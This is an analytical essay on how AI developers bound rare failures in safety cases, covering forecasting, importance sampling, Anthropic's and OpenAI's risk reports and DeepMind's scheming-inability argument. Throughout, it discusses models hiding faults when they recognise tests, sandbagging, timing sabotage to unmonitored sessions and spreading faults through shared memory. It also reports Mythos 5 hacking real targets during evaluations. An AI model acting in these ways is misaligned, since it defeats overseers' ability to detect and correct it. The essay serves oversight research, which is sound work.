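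A kind of query missing from the test set has the opposite effect. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that always brings out the harm. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of this kind, while 100,000 real queries would include about ten. The fitted line then describes only the other queries, and its forecast could be too low by any factor. An extreme case is a model that does harm in ten contexts in a million and is otherwise harmless, because there are no near misses to fit a line to.

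This seems to happen with real prompts too. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and in one of the worse cases it was off by a factor of about 60.

One proposal is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. The training procedure repeatedly splits a set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, makes a forecast for the deployment from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on average, compared with a factor of less than six for ordinary training against leaks.

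However, a forecast can become more accurate while leaks become more likely. In one version without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%. The main version prevents this by using only changes that would lower a prompt's risk score. The approach looks useful for failures that developers can already measure, but it has been tried only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. A model could also lower its score by leaking the password later in the reply, though Schwarzer and Niekum found no leaks in 8,064 longer replies from each trained model they audited.

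### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Other researchers try to estimate the probability of a rare failure directly instead of extrapolating to it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. Given a distribution of inputs, the task is to estimate the probability that the model's output has some property, when that probability may be far below 1/n. Ordinary sampling almost always yields no examples in that range, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>.

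The usual remedy is importance sampling, which makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it to a model's replies to a single query. They adjust the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version q of the original model p, draw k replies x<sub>i</sub> from q, and calculate

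$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure.

With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling with the same number would find nothing 95% of the time. In tests, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match ordinary sampling. This is a large reduction, but it doesn't close the thousandfold gap between a million tests and a billion uses.

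The results also show that testing one reply per query can miss many failures. When Angell and colleagues took the most predictable reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random replies per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Wording mattered even more. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of answering a paraphrase that asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently".

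Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the rest, and the predictions were reliable. But each request had 25 paraphrases, which they split at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The test is therefore weak evidence that such predictions would be reliable for kinds of request that a developer has never seen.

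Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose a model leaks a password openly once in a million replies and in code ten times in a million. If the unsafe version nearly always leaks openly, a thousand samples will probably contain no coded leaks, and the estimate will be about one in a million instead of eleven. If a coded leak does appear, its enormous weight will make the estimate far too high.

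Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They report that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods avoids zeros by splitting the model's internal activity into two components and recombining them as if they were independent. The components are not independent, and the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

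Parulekar and Liu's alternative estimates the chance of a rare event in stages. It finds internal states that are somewhat close to producing the output, then closer ones among those, and multiplies the chances of passing each stage. Nine stages with a one in ten chance each would give one in a billion. This method was less biased than the recombination method, but the recombination method did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side.

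These experiments estimate the chance of a single next word in models with one to four layers, which is very different from estimating the chance of sabotage. Angell and colleagues work with full replies, but from models that don't reason before answering, and their method needs access to the weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a method for testers without that access. Schwarzer and Niekum point out a further problem for agents, which is that making failures common may itself be dangerous.

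### When the tests share a blind spot

The n in the 3/n limit is the number of independent tests, which may be far smaller than the number of runs. Suppose a developer runs three million tests, made up of 1,000 scenarios with 3,000 small variations each, and whether the model fails depends only on the scenario. The developer then has only 1,000 independent tests, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. That allows three million failures in a billion uses, instead of the thousand allowed if all three million tests were independent.

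If tests leave out even a small share of real use, that share can cause far more failures than the limit allows. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the worst scores under two distributions can differ by any amount in a large enough deployment, however similar the distributions are by two standard measures. Checking that test traffic resembles real traffic overall therefore doesn't show that the tests cover the uses that cause rare failures.

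All these methods fail if a model withholds a behaviour whenever it recognises a test. The near misses could then be absent too, leaving nothing to extrapolate from. Importance sampling might still give a warning, because the altered model could reveal a kind of sabotage that the original was withholding. But the correction would weight that sabotage by the original model's chance of committing it in the test, which is close to zero, so the estimate could be far too low for the bank even if it was accurate for the test.

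## What developers' risk reports claim about misalignment

Developers have to decide whether to deploy a model without a test that no model could deceive. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports explaining why it thinks its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on bad motives. The wording and scope of its central claim have changed with almost every report.

### From the model's goals to its behaviour in a context

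*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on hundreds of people and examined nine representative pathways to catastrophe. Bowman found that without monitoring, current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things". Anthropic therefore couldn't argue that its models were too weak to do damage, and had to make claims about what they tend to do.

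The pilot claimed that the models had no "consistent, coherent dangerous goals". This claim is narrow enough that it could be true of a model that plants a flaw whenever a file header names one particular company. Such a model behaves dangerously but hardly has a consistent goal. Anthropic (2025) also found the evidence much more reassuring for some pathways than for others.

The later reports grew out of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under an earlier version (Anthropic, 2023), the company had to make an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it. But ruling out a crossing had become difficult and more subjective than the company liked, so it published a report anyway, as it had promised when it released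 the previous model.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 claims that experience with earlier models and with training gives little reason to expect dangerous misalignment. It also claims that the alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations carried out before release, found "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment", and that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 uses the same structure. In April, Anthropic again denied that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence.

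In the second claim, Anthropic denied dangerous goals outright ("no") but said only that context-dependent misalignment, which appears in particular and possibly rare contexts, was "limited".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context, instead of starting from goals. The computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for instance as unethical or illegal. This definition makes it much easier to say what a claim covers. The model in the earlier example, with ten bad contexts in a million, is misaligned in those ten and aligned in the rest.

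The definition leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. thezvi objects that the threat model built on it concerns deliberate harm, while most of what went wrong around the Hugging Face attack was incidental damage by agents pursuing other goals. The objection seems right about the scope of the report. A bank whose backups disappear because an agent filled the disk has lost its data even if the agent's reasoning was unobjectionable.

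### A sum of three risks

The August report covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release. It describes eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could slack off on safety research or sabotage it, plant backdoors or poisoned training data to help later models, copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission, or interfere with other AI developers or governments.

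Within these pathways, Anthropic sorts misalignment that nobody deliberately created into three kinds. Known misalignment is whatever the company has reason to think exists. The rest is unknown, and it is either pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a wide range of contexts, or context-dependent. The total is

$$R = R_{\text{known}} + R_{\text{pervasive}} + R_{\text{context}}, \qquad R_i = P_i \times H_i \times U_i,$$

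where P is the chance that this kind of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does and nothing stops it, and U is the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No level given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
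| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, taken together with the harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

Each row depends on a different factor. Known misalignment does exist, so Claim 2 is about how little harm it does. The bad behaviour that Anthropic has seen mostly looks like a model trying too hard to finish its task. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, is a gap in that argument because it is hard to detect. Another gap is that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests when it published the report. The argument about pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on it being very unlikely to exist.

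Two further claims cover what the sum leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are enough, and the argument for it is mostly that Anthropic thought hard and these were the pathways it found. thezvi argues that having dealt with eight listed dangers is little evidence about unlisted ones, unless the eight were a held-out test, meaning dangers that nobody had specifically prepared for. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Anthropic reasons that an effective backdoor would be hard to hide during training and that few people have a motive to insert one.

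As thezvi also points out, the formula is an accounting identity, so it is true whatever the risks are and useful only if somebody can estimate the factors. The factors also can't be estimated separately. Suppose a company's oversight has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of being broken, and that it misses pervasive misalignment 1% of the time if it works and 90% of the time if it is broken. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed, the chance that the oversight is broken is 91%. For this reason thezvi rejects Claim 6, that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent the harm, though Anthropic concedes part of the point by saying only "somewhat".

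### Why a widespread fault is easier to rule out

Anthropic is more confident that pervasive misalignment is absent than that context-dependent misalignment is. The formula given earlier for a clean test record supports this. A fault that always appears in a share f of contexts escapes n independent random tests with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, which falls as f rises.

If a fault appears in a tenth of contexts, 29 tests have a 95% chance of finding it, and 100 tests miss it about 3 times in 100,000. If it appears in one context in a million, 100 tests miss it 99.99% of the time, and it takes about three million tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

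This assumes that the model doesn't hide the fault. If the fault occurs in a tenth of contexts but the model hides it 99 times out of 100, then 100 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. If the model hides it in every test, no number of tests will find it.

Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is meant to deal with this. A model would need such capabilities to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. They include reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of its written reasoning, disguising its actions, and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. Anthropic's evidence is that its models are bad at these things. Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, because it allows Anthropic to treat misalignment it hasn't seen as probably absent, but Claim 1 isn't itself part of the sum.

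Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a given fault, and the model then passes 100 random tests. The table gives the probability of the fault after those tests.

| Chance that a faulty model would hide the fault in every test | Fault in a tenth of contexts | Fault in one context in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 in a million | 10% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 10% |

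For the widespread fault, the chance that the model hides it soon matters more than the number of tests. If that chance is 1%, the figure would stay at 0.11% even with a million tests instead of a hundred. For the rare fault, 100 tests are almost worthless even if the model hides nothing.

The chance in the first column is also conditional on the model being faulty. thezvi argues that evaluation awareness could considerably undermine alignment assessments, and would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. He adds that the evidence for Claim 1 comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. A model that fails when a developer asks it to hide something could be failing on purpose to seem bad at hiding. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that the model may have stronger covert capabilities and more evaluation awareness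 than the company believes.

Anthropic gives four grounds for Claim 3, and none of them alone makes pervasive misalignment "very unlikely":

1. Earlier Claude models, which it trained in similar ways, showed nothing of the kind.
2. When researchers trained models to be pervasively misaligned on purpose, the results weren't subtle. Anthropic is less sure of this ground since the Hugging Face attack.
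3. The training of these particular models probably didn't produce it.
4. The alignment assessment didn't find it.

The first and fourth grounds both assume that the misalignment would have been visible, so the four overlapping grounds support Claim 3 less than four independent ones would. If the first and fourth each had an independent 10% chance of being wrongly reassuring, the chance that both were would be 1%. Adding a 5% chance that the models can hide the misalignment, making both grounds misleading, raises that to about 6%. I still expect Claim 3 to be true, as thezvi does.

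### Where the rare fault goes

The arithmetic makes the line between the two kinds of misalignment look clearer than it is. Anthropic expects pervasive misalignment to show up in training or evaluation, and calls misalignment context-dependent if its triggers are narrow enough for both to miss it. But thezvi notes that the trigger could be the model's confidence that it isn't in a test. If a model sabotaged code in every real session and in no test, it would be misaligned in nearly all of its use, yet its misalignment would count as context-dependent because testing missed it. Claim 3 would still hold, and Claim 4 would have to address the risk.

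The grounds for Claim 4 parallel those for Claim 3, but each is weaker because rare behaviour leaves fewer traces. Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't reliable enough to do so. This seems the strongest argument for now, but it depends on models' limited capability, so it weakens with each more capable model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer register gains in capability.

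Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent the harm. For harm that people can still reverse, the argument is that a model would need several attempts, some of them would happen where somebody is looking, and noticing one would be enough for people to respond. If each attempt had a 20% chance of being noticed, ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of noticing at least one. thezvi doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the minor misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate. If it didn't, people might notice the attempts without responding to them.

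A rare fault may also become common. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that misalignment could spread between running copies of a model, especially as companies give agents lasting memory and access to more of each other's context. Suppose a fault appears in one session in a million, and the agent in that session writes a note into a memory that a tenth of all sessions read. If the note passes the fault on, a fault that no realistic amount of testing would have found now affects one session in ten. Sampling sessions again after release would then easily detect it. Redwood Research says that, apart from Anthropic's report on Mythos, company risk reports haven't explicitly discussed this danger.

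### Why the rating rose

In June 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk as very low. The executive summary of its Mythos 5 system card at first called the alignment risk "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" because it had become less certain. The Next Web quotes the company as saying that the change followed "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", although its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating.

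Some of those incidents were Anthropic's own, and a letter from the office of US Representative Casar recounts the company's answers to his questions. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months, until it began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but went on to conclude that it was still in a simulation.

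thezvi puts the number of runs with unintended internet access at 141,006, with three incidents of hacking real targets. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the runs at random would miss all three kinds of incident about 98% of the time. This is the arithmetic of the rare fault in a real case.

The incidents don't refute Claim 1, because Mythos 5 apparently wrote its reasoning down and wasn't hiding anything, and nobody had looked. But the incidents do count against any argument that "we would have noticed", which the claims about earlier models and about safeguards both rely on. Calling the change an allowance for uncertainty understates it, because a three-month delay is evidence about how quickly Anthropic notices things.

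The old rating also has a consistency problem. thezvi observes that Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". If the words mean the same thing throughout, the total risk can't be "very low" when one of its parts is only "low".

Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft, with access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the review found the section largely faithful but one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. This bears directly on the alignment assessment, because a model that has trained on a test may pass it without behaving well elsewhere. The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic called the criticisms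 fair. The review isn't independent evidence, since the model was assessing its own maker's case for trusting it, but the specific facts it raised are useful because Anthropic could check them.

### What METR was able to review

Anthropic published two reviews with the 2025 pilot, one by an internal team and one by METR. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both. METR could read everything Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the removals were appropriate.

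METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that this section of Anthropic's February report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, and METR thinks the results provide little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The section is about automating AI research, so the criticism doesn't apply to the claims about misalignment, but the underlying complaint might, since those claims also reduce many informal judgments to a single word.

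For the August report, METR reviewed the misalignment section itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process.

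Under these terms, reviewers can check whether the evidence, as Anthropic describes it, supports the conclusions. They can't find transcripts that Anthropic overlooked, such as those that contained the 2026 incidents. A stronger check on Claim 3 would let outsiders choose which transcripts to read, or give them a model with a planted fault and see whether the company's assessment finds it. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms to change because Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators.

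### OpenAI's claims about Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra instead contains an expected-rate claim about one distribution of tasks. In the simulation of internal work described earlier, graders flagged serious misbehaviour in about 1 in 1,600 of Astra's runs and 1 in 740 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Later use can contradict these numbers, which makes the claim easier to prove wrong than anything in Anthropic's sum.

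The comparison between models also can't show by itself that the new model is acceptable. Halving the rate of misbehaviour is enough only if the old rate was nearly acceptable, which requires a separate judgment. The figures cover only misbehaviour that graders recognise, which corresponds roughly to Anthropic's known misalignment. The same detection arithmetic applies to unknown kinds. If a fault were always visible when it occurred and graders never missed it, a random sample as large as the simulation's 54,218 tasks would reveal it about 99.6% of the time if it occurred in 1 in 10,000 tasks, but only about 5% of the time if it occurred in one in a million.

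OpenAI applied a different standard to Astra's hacking skills. Axios reported in August that it slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. In arguments about misalignment, a failure to find the danger instead counts as evidence that it is absent. The difference is partly reasonable, since a developer can train and prompt a model to show its full ability, while nobody knows how to make it show a tendency that it is concealing. But that is also a reason to be less confident about the tendency than about the skill.

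## Which form of claim a safety case needs

Anthropic's ratings and OpenAI's flag rates are hard to compare, partly because they support different decisions. A developer can launch a chatbot that occasionally says it searched the web when it didn't, and fix the problem later. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't fix the copies that others have downloaded. Before choosing a form of claim, a developer therefore needs to know who will choose the contexts in which the model is used, how often it will be used, how harmful and how reversible a single failure would be, and whether it can withdraw the model.

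### What to ask about the decision

An average rate is a fair guide to what ordinary users will encounter, but not to what attackers can find. A model that can tell its contexts apart may also act like an attacker inside the company, committing sabotage only in sessions that nobody monitors.

The limit ε depends on how severe a failure is and how many times the model will be used. If a developer can tolerate K failures in N uses, the failure rate has to stay below K/N. A developer that can tolerate 100,000 invented web searches in a billion uses needs a rate below 1 in 10,000, which 30,000 tests without a failure would support with 95% confidence. If the developer wants at most a 1% chance of even one failure in a million uses, the limit is about 1 in 100 million, and supporting it with the same confidence would take 300 million tests without a failure. That many tests is impractical for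 long coding tasks, so the developer would do better to make each failure less harmful, for example by keeping backups that the agent can't reach.

Some harms happen too fast to stop or can't be undone, so a developer can't wait for the first failure and learn from it. The criteria for tracking a dangerous capability in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) require the risk to be "instantaneous or irremediable" as well as severe.

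With other harm, withdrawal makes a large difference. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses and people use it a million times a day. It will fail 30 times if its developer notices the problem and withdraws it within three days, but 3,650 times in a year if the developer can't withdraw it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can now stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. But somebody has to notice a problem before giving that instruction, and Anthropic took about three months to notice the first of its models' attacks on real targets.

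### Four decisions

An expected-rate claim suits a hosted chat service with ordinary users, because most failures are minor and the developer can compare its forecast with real use and then change the model.

A single average isn't enough, though. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) is about autonomous robots that keep learning, but its standard is useful here too. The paper argues that nobody can eliminate misalignment, so the risk left after all precautions is acceptable only if it is limited and justified and its assessment stays open to revision. Whether a risk is limited depends on its likelihood and severity, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible. Whether it is justified depends on who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress. A chat service with a tiny average failure rate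 could fall short if most failures affect people with delusional beliefs, so its developer also needs a rate for each vulnerable group.

When the same service faces malicious users, its safety case needs a bounded worst-case claim. Safety engineering offers less help here. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers usually argue a system is safe under the conditions they designed it for and when people use it as intended. The misuse safety case described earlier fills this gap by specifying which attackers it covers. The developer can patch a hosted service after a jailbreak but can't take back instructions for making a pathogen, so the claim has to cover the harm attackers can do before the patch.

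An agent that its developer uses internally with wide permissions has fewer uses than a chatbot, but one failure could corrupt the next model's training or disable the monitoring that should catch it. An average over employees' tasks, like the one from OpenAI's simulation of Astra, is reasonable evidence about careless failures but weak evidence about sabotage that a model delays until the right moment. To address sabotage, the developer needs a conditional claim that no run can do unacceptable damage as long as the permissions, sandbox and monitoring work. Given the limits on universal proof, the developer should make universal claims only about actions that a monitor can list and stop.

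OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As a model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls. This is understandable, since an agent in a sealed sandbox can't do much useful work, but it means that claims about propensity matter most when the agent can do the most damage.

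OpenAI has asked Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors, to examine claims of this kind. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside the company for four months and assess these four claims:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
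4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claim about training concerns causes, so it could support predictions about new contexts if anyone understood those causes well enough. The claim about red-teaming covers only contexts that testers can create. The claim about internal use describes past behavior, which might not predict future behavior if the model or its permissions change. The claims about red-teaming and internal use both depend on the claim about detectability, because neither testing nor past use would reveal subversion that nobody can detect.

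Publishing the weights is the hardest of the four decisions to support. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats it as one type of deployment, alongside access through an API, but the developer gives up nearly all control. Anyone can remove the safeguards or retrain the model, and nobody can recall the copies. A claim about the original model's tendencies still matters to people who use it unchanged, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can turn the model into. The developer needs a bounded worst-case claim about attackers who hold the weights, which in practice means showing that the model can't give them much help even after skilled retraining. The claim must also hold indefinitely, because somebody may invent a scaffold two years after the release that makes the model much more capable.

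| Decision | Who chooses the contexts | Form of claim | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat, ordinary users | Users who aren't looking for failures | Expected rate, overall and for vulnerable groups | Fairly good: replayed conversations before release, real rates afterwards |
| Hosted chat, malicious users | Attackers, who may share methods | Bounded worst case | Moderate: red-teaming and bounties, which soon go out of date |
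| Agent inside its developer | Employees, the agent and perhaps a model choosing its moment | Conditional on containment and monitoring, plus an expected rate for careless failures | Fair for careless failures, weak for concealed sabotage |
| Release of the weights | Anyone, with no end date | Bounded worst case for attackers who can retrain the model | Capability tests after retraining, but little about future methods |

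### Arguing that the model can't do it

If a model is unable to do a certain kind of harm, its developer doesn't need to know whether it tends to. Google DeepMind made an argument of this sort in 2025 about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer doesn't want. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
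2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

It follows that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming. Neither premise is about what Gemini tends to do. The conclusion covers every context in which the premises hold, because a rare prompt won't make a model scheme successfully if it lacks the stealth to do so.

However, failing a test of stealth shows that a model lacks stealth only if the model was trying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) objects that DeepMind's argument includes no proof that Gemini wasn't sandbagging. DeepMind therefore still needs the propensity claim that Gemini doesn't deliberately underperform on these tests. This is much narrower than a claim about all of Gemini's behaviour in deployment, and a developer can support it by training the model to do its best on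 such tasks.

Sandbagging also weakens the protection of requiring two abilities, because a model that sandbags would hide both. If there is a 10% chance that Gemini has each ability despite failing the tests, the chance that it has both could be close to 10%, rather than the 1% it would be if the two were independent.

The reviewers dispute the first premise too, because people have caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both events were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike case shows that a single approved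 change can do severe damage, so a misaligned model that was allowed to release updates might need to deceive its overseers only once.

Barrett and colleagues also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it as exploratory research. "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers found the tests moderately good evidence that Gemini lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak evidence that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Weak evidence might be enough to let ten researchers use a model that can only read files, but it would be nowhere near enough for a model that edits Android. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so the company may have had answers that it didn't publish.

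Even a good inability argument stops holding eventually. It depends on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes models more useful.

### One decision or a system's whole life

An earlier paper by Clymer and others (2024) builds safety cases from arguments about inability, safeguards and trustworthiness, which correspond roughly to the forms of claim discussed here. An inability argument concerns capability in every relevant context. A safeguards argument is conditional on the safeguards working, and if the model might resist them, it is also a worst-case claim with the model as the attacker. Only a trustworthiness argument depends mainly on what the model tends to do. It is therefore the hardest to support, and developers will need it most as inability arguments stop holding.

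The 2024 paper concentrates on deployment decisions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this misses much of what a safety case is for. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when design begins and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers instead argue that a system is safe because they can't find anything wrong with it at deployment.

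This criticism seems right about claims that depend on a clean test record. It also suggests that every claim should come with a list of changes that would invalidate it, such as a new tool or a new group of users. But the comparison with aircraft engines is limited, because engineers know which design decisions keep a turbine blade from breaking, while nobody knows which training decisions reliably stop a model from scheming. Long, a doctoral student in the same safety assurance community at York as Feakins and colleagues, similarly doubts that the methods will work for advanced AI, because applying them immediately raises scientific questions that nobody has answered.

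Feakins and colleagues' discussion of residual risk shows why the decision has to come first. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining risk. Whether the developer should accept it depends on what the 1% measures. If it were the share of an internal agent's real tasks in which the agent schemes, an agent doing a thousand tasks a day would scheme in up to ten of them. If it is the share of tests designed to provoke scheming, the rate in real use could be far lower, or higher if the model recognised the tests.

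Feakins and colleagues also recommend a principle from British safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, the person responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They offer the principle as a way to handle existential catastrophe, whose severity otherwise appears infinite. But if the severity were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate, so the principle helps only after somebody has assigned the catastrophe a finite severity.

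OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes starting safety cases before deployment. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

The technical guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes and store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run from going ahead. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the organisational rules:

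- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to reply.
- The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

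This mostly amounts to a conditional claim with people responsible for its assumptions. That makes sense for training, because each update changes the model and a claim about its tendencies could be out of date within hours. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, so a developer that followed them all would still need a separate case for each of the four decisions above.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doesn't think that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevented it. For a claim about propensities, this is clearly right, because an agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails has shown the same tendency as one that succeeds.

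Westover (2026) is more pessimistic in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies would end up with approval for dangerous work. This is a strong objection to relying on safety cases for powerful internal agents, where the evidence about concealed sabotage is weakest. It is much weaker against an expected-rate claim about a chatbot, which anyone with access to the traffic can check.

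### A harm budget with invented numbers

Most real decisions involve ordinary users, attackers and assumptions that may fail, so a safety case has to combine several forms of claim. Suppose a developer hosts a coding agent for other companies, and counts it as one incident when a customer's data is destroyed or leaked. All the numbers here are invented. The developer decides to accept an expected ten incidents a year and divides that budget into three parts. The expected number of incidents is

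$$H = Npu + Aqd + P(\text{not } S)\,L.$$

In the first term, N is the number of tasks, p is the rate of serious failures and u is the share of those failures that safeguards don't prevent. In the second, A is the number of attackers, q is each attacker's chance of success and d is the number of customers harmed per success. In the third, P(not S) is the chance that an important assumption is false that year, and L is the number of customers harmed before the developer notices and withdraws the agent.

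| Part | Invented numbers | Budget | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 10 million tasks, 1 failure in a million, safeguards miss 10% | 2 | 1 |
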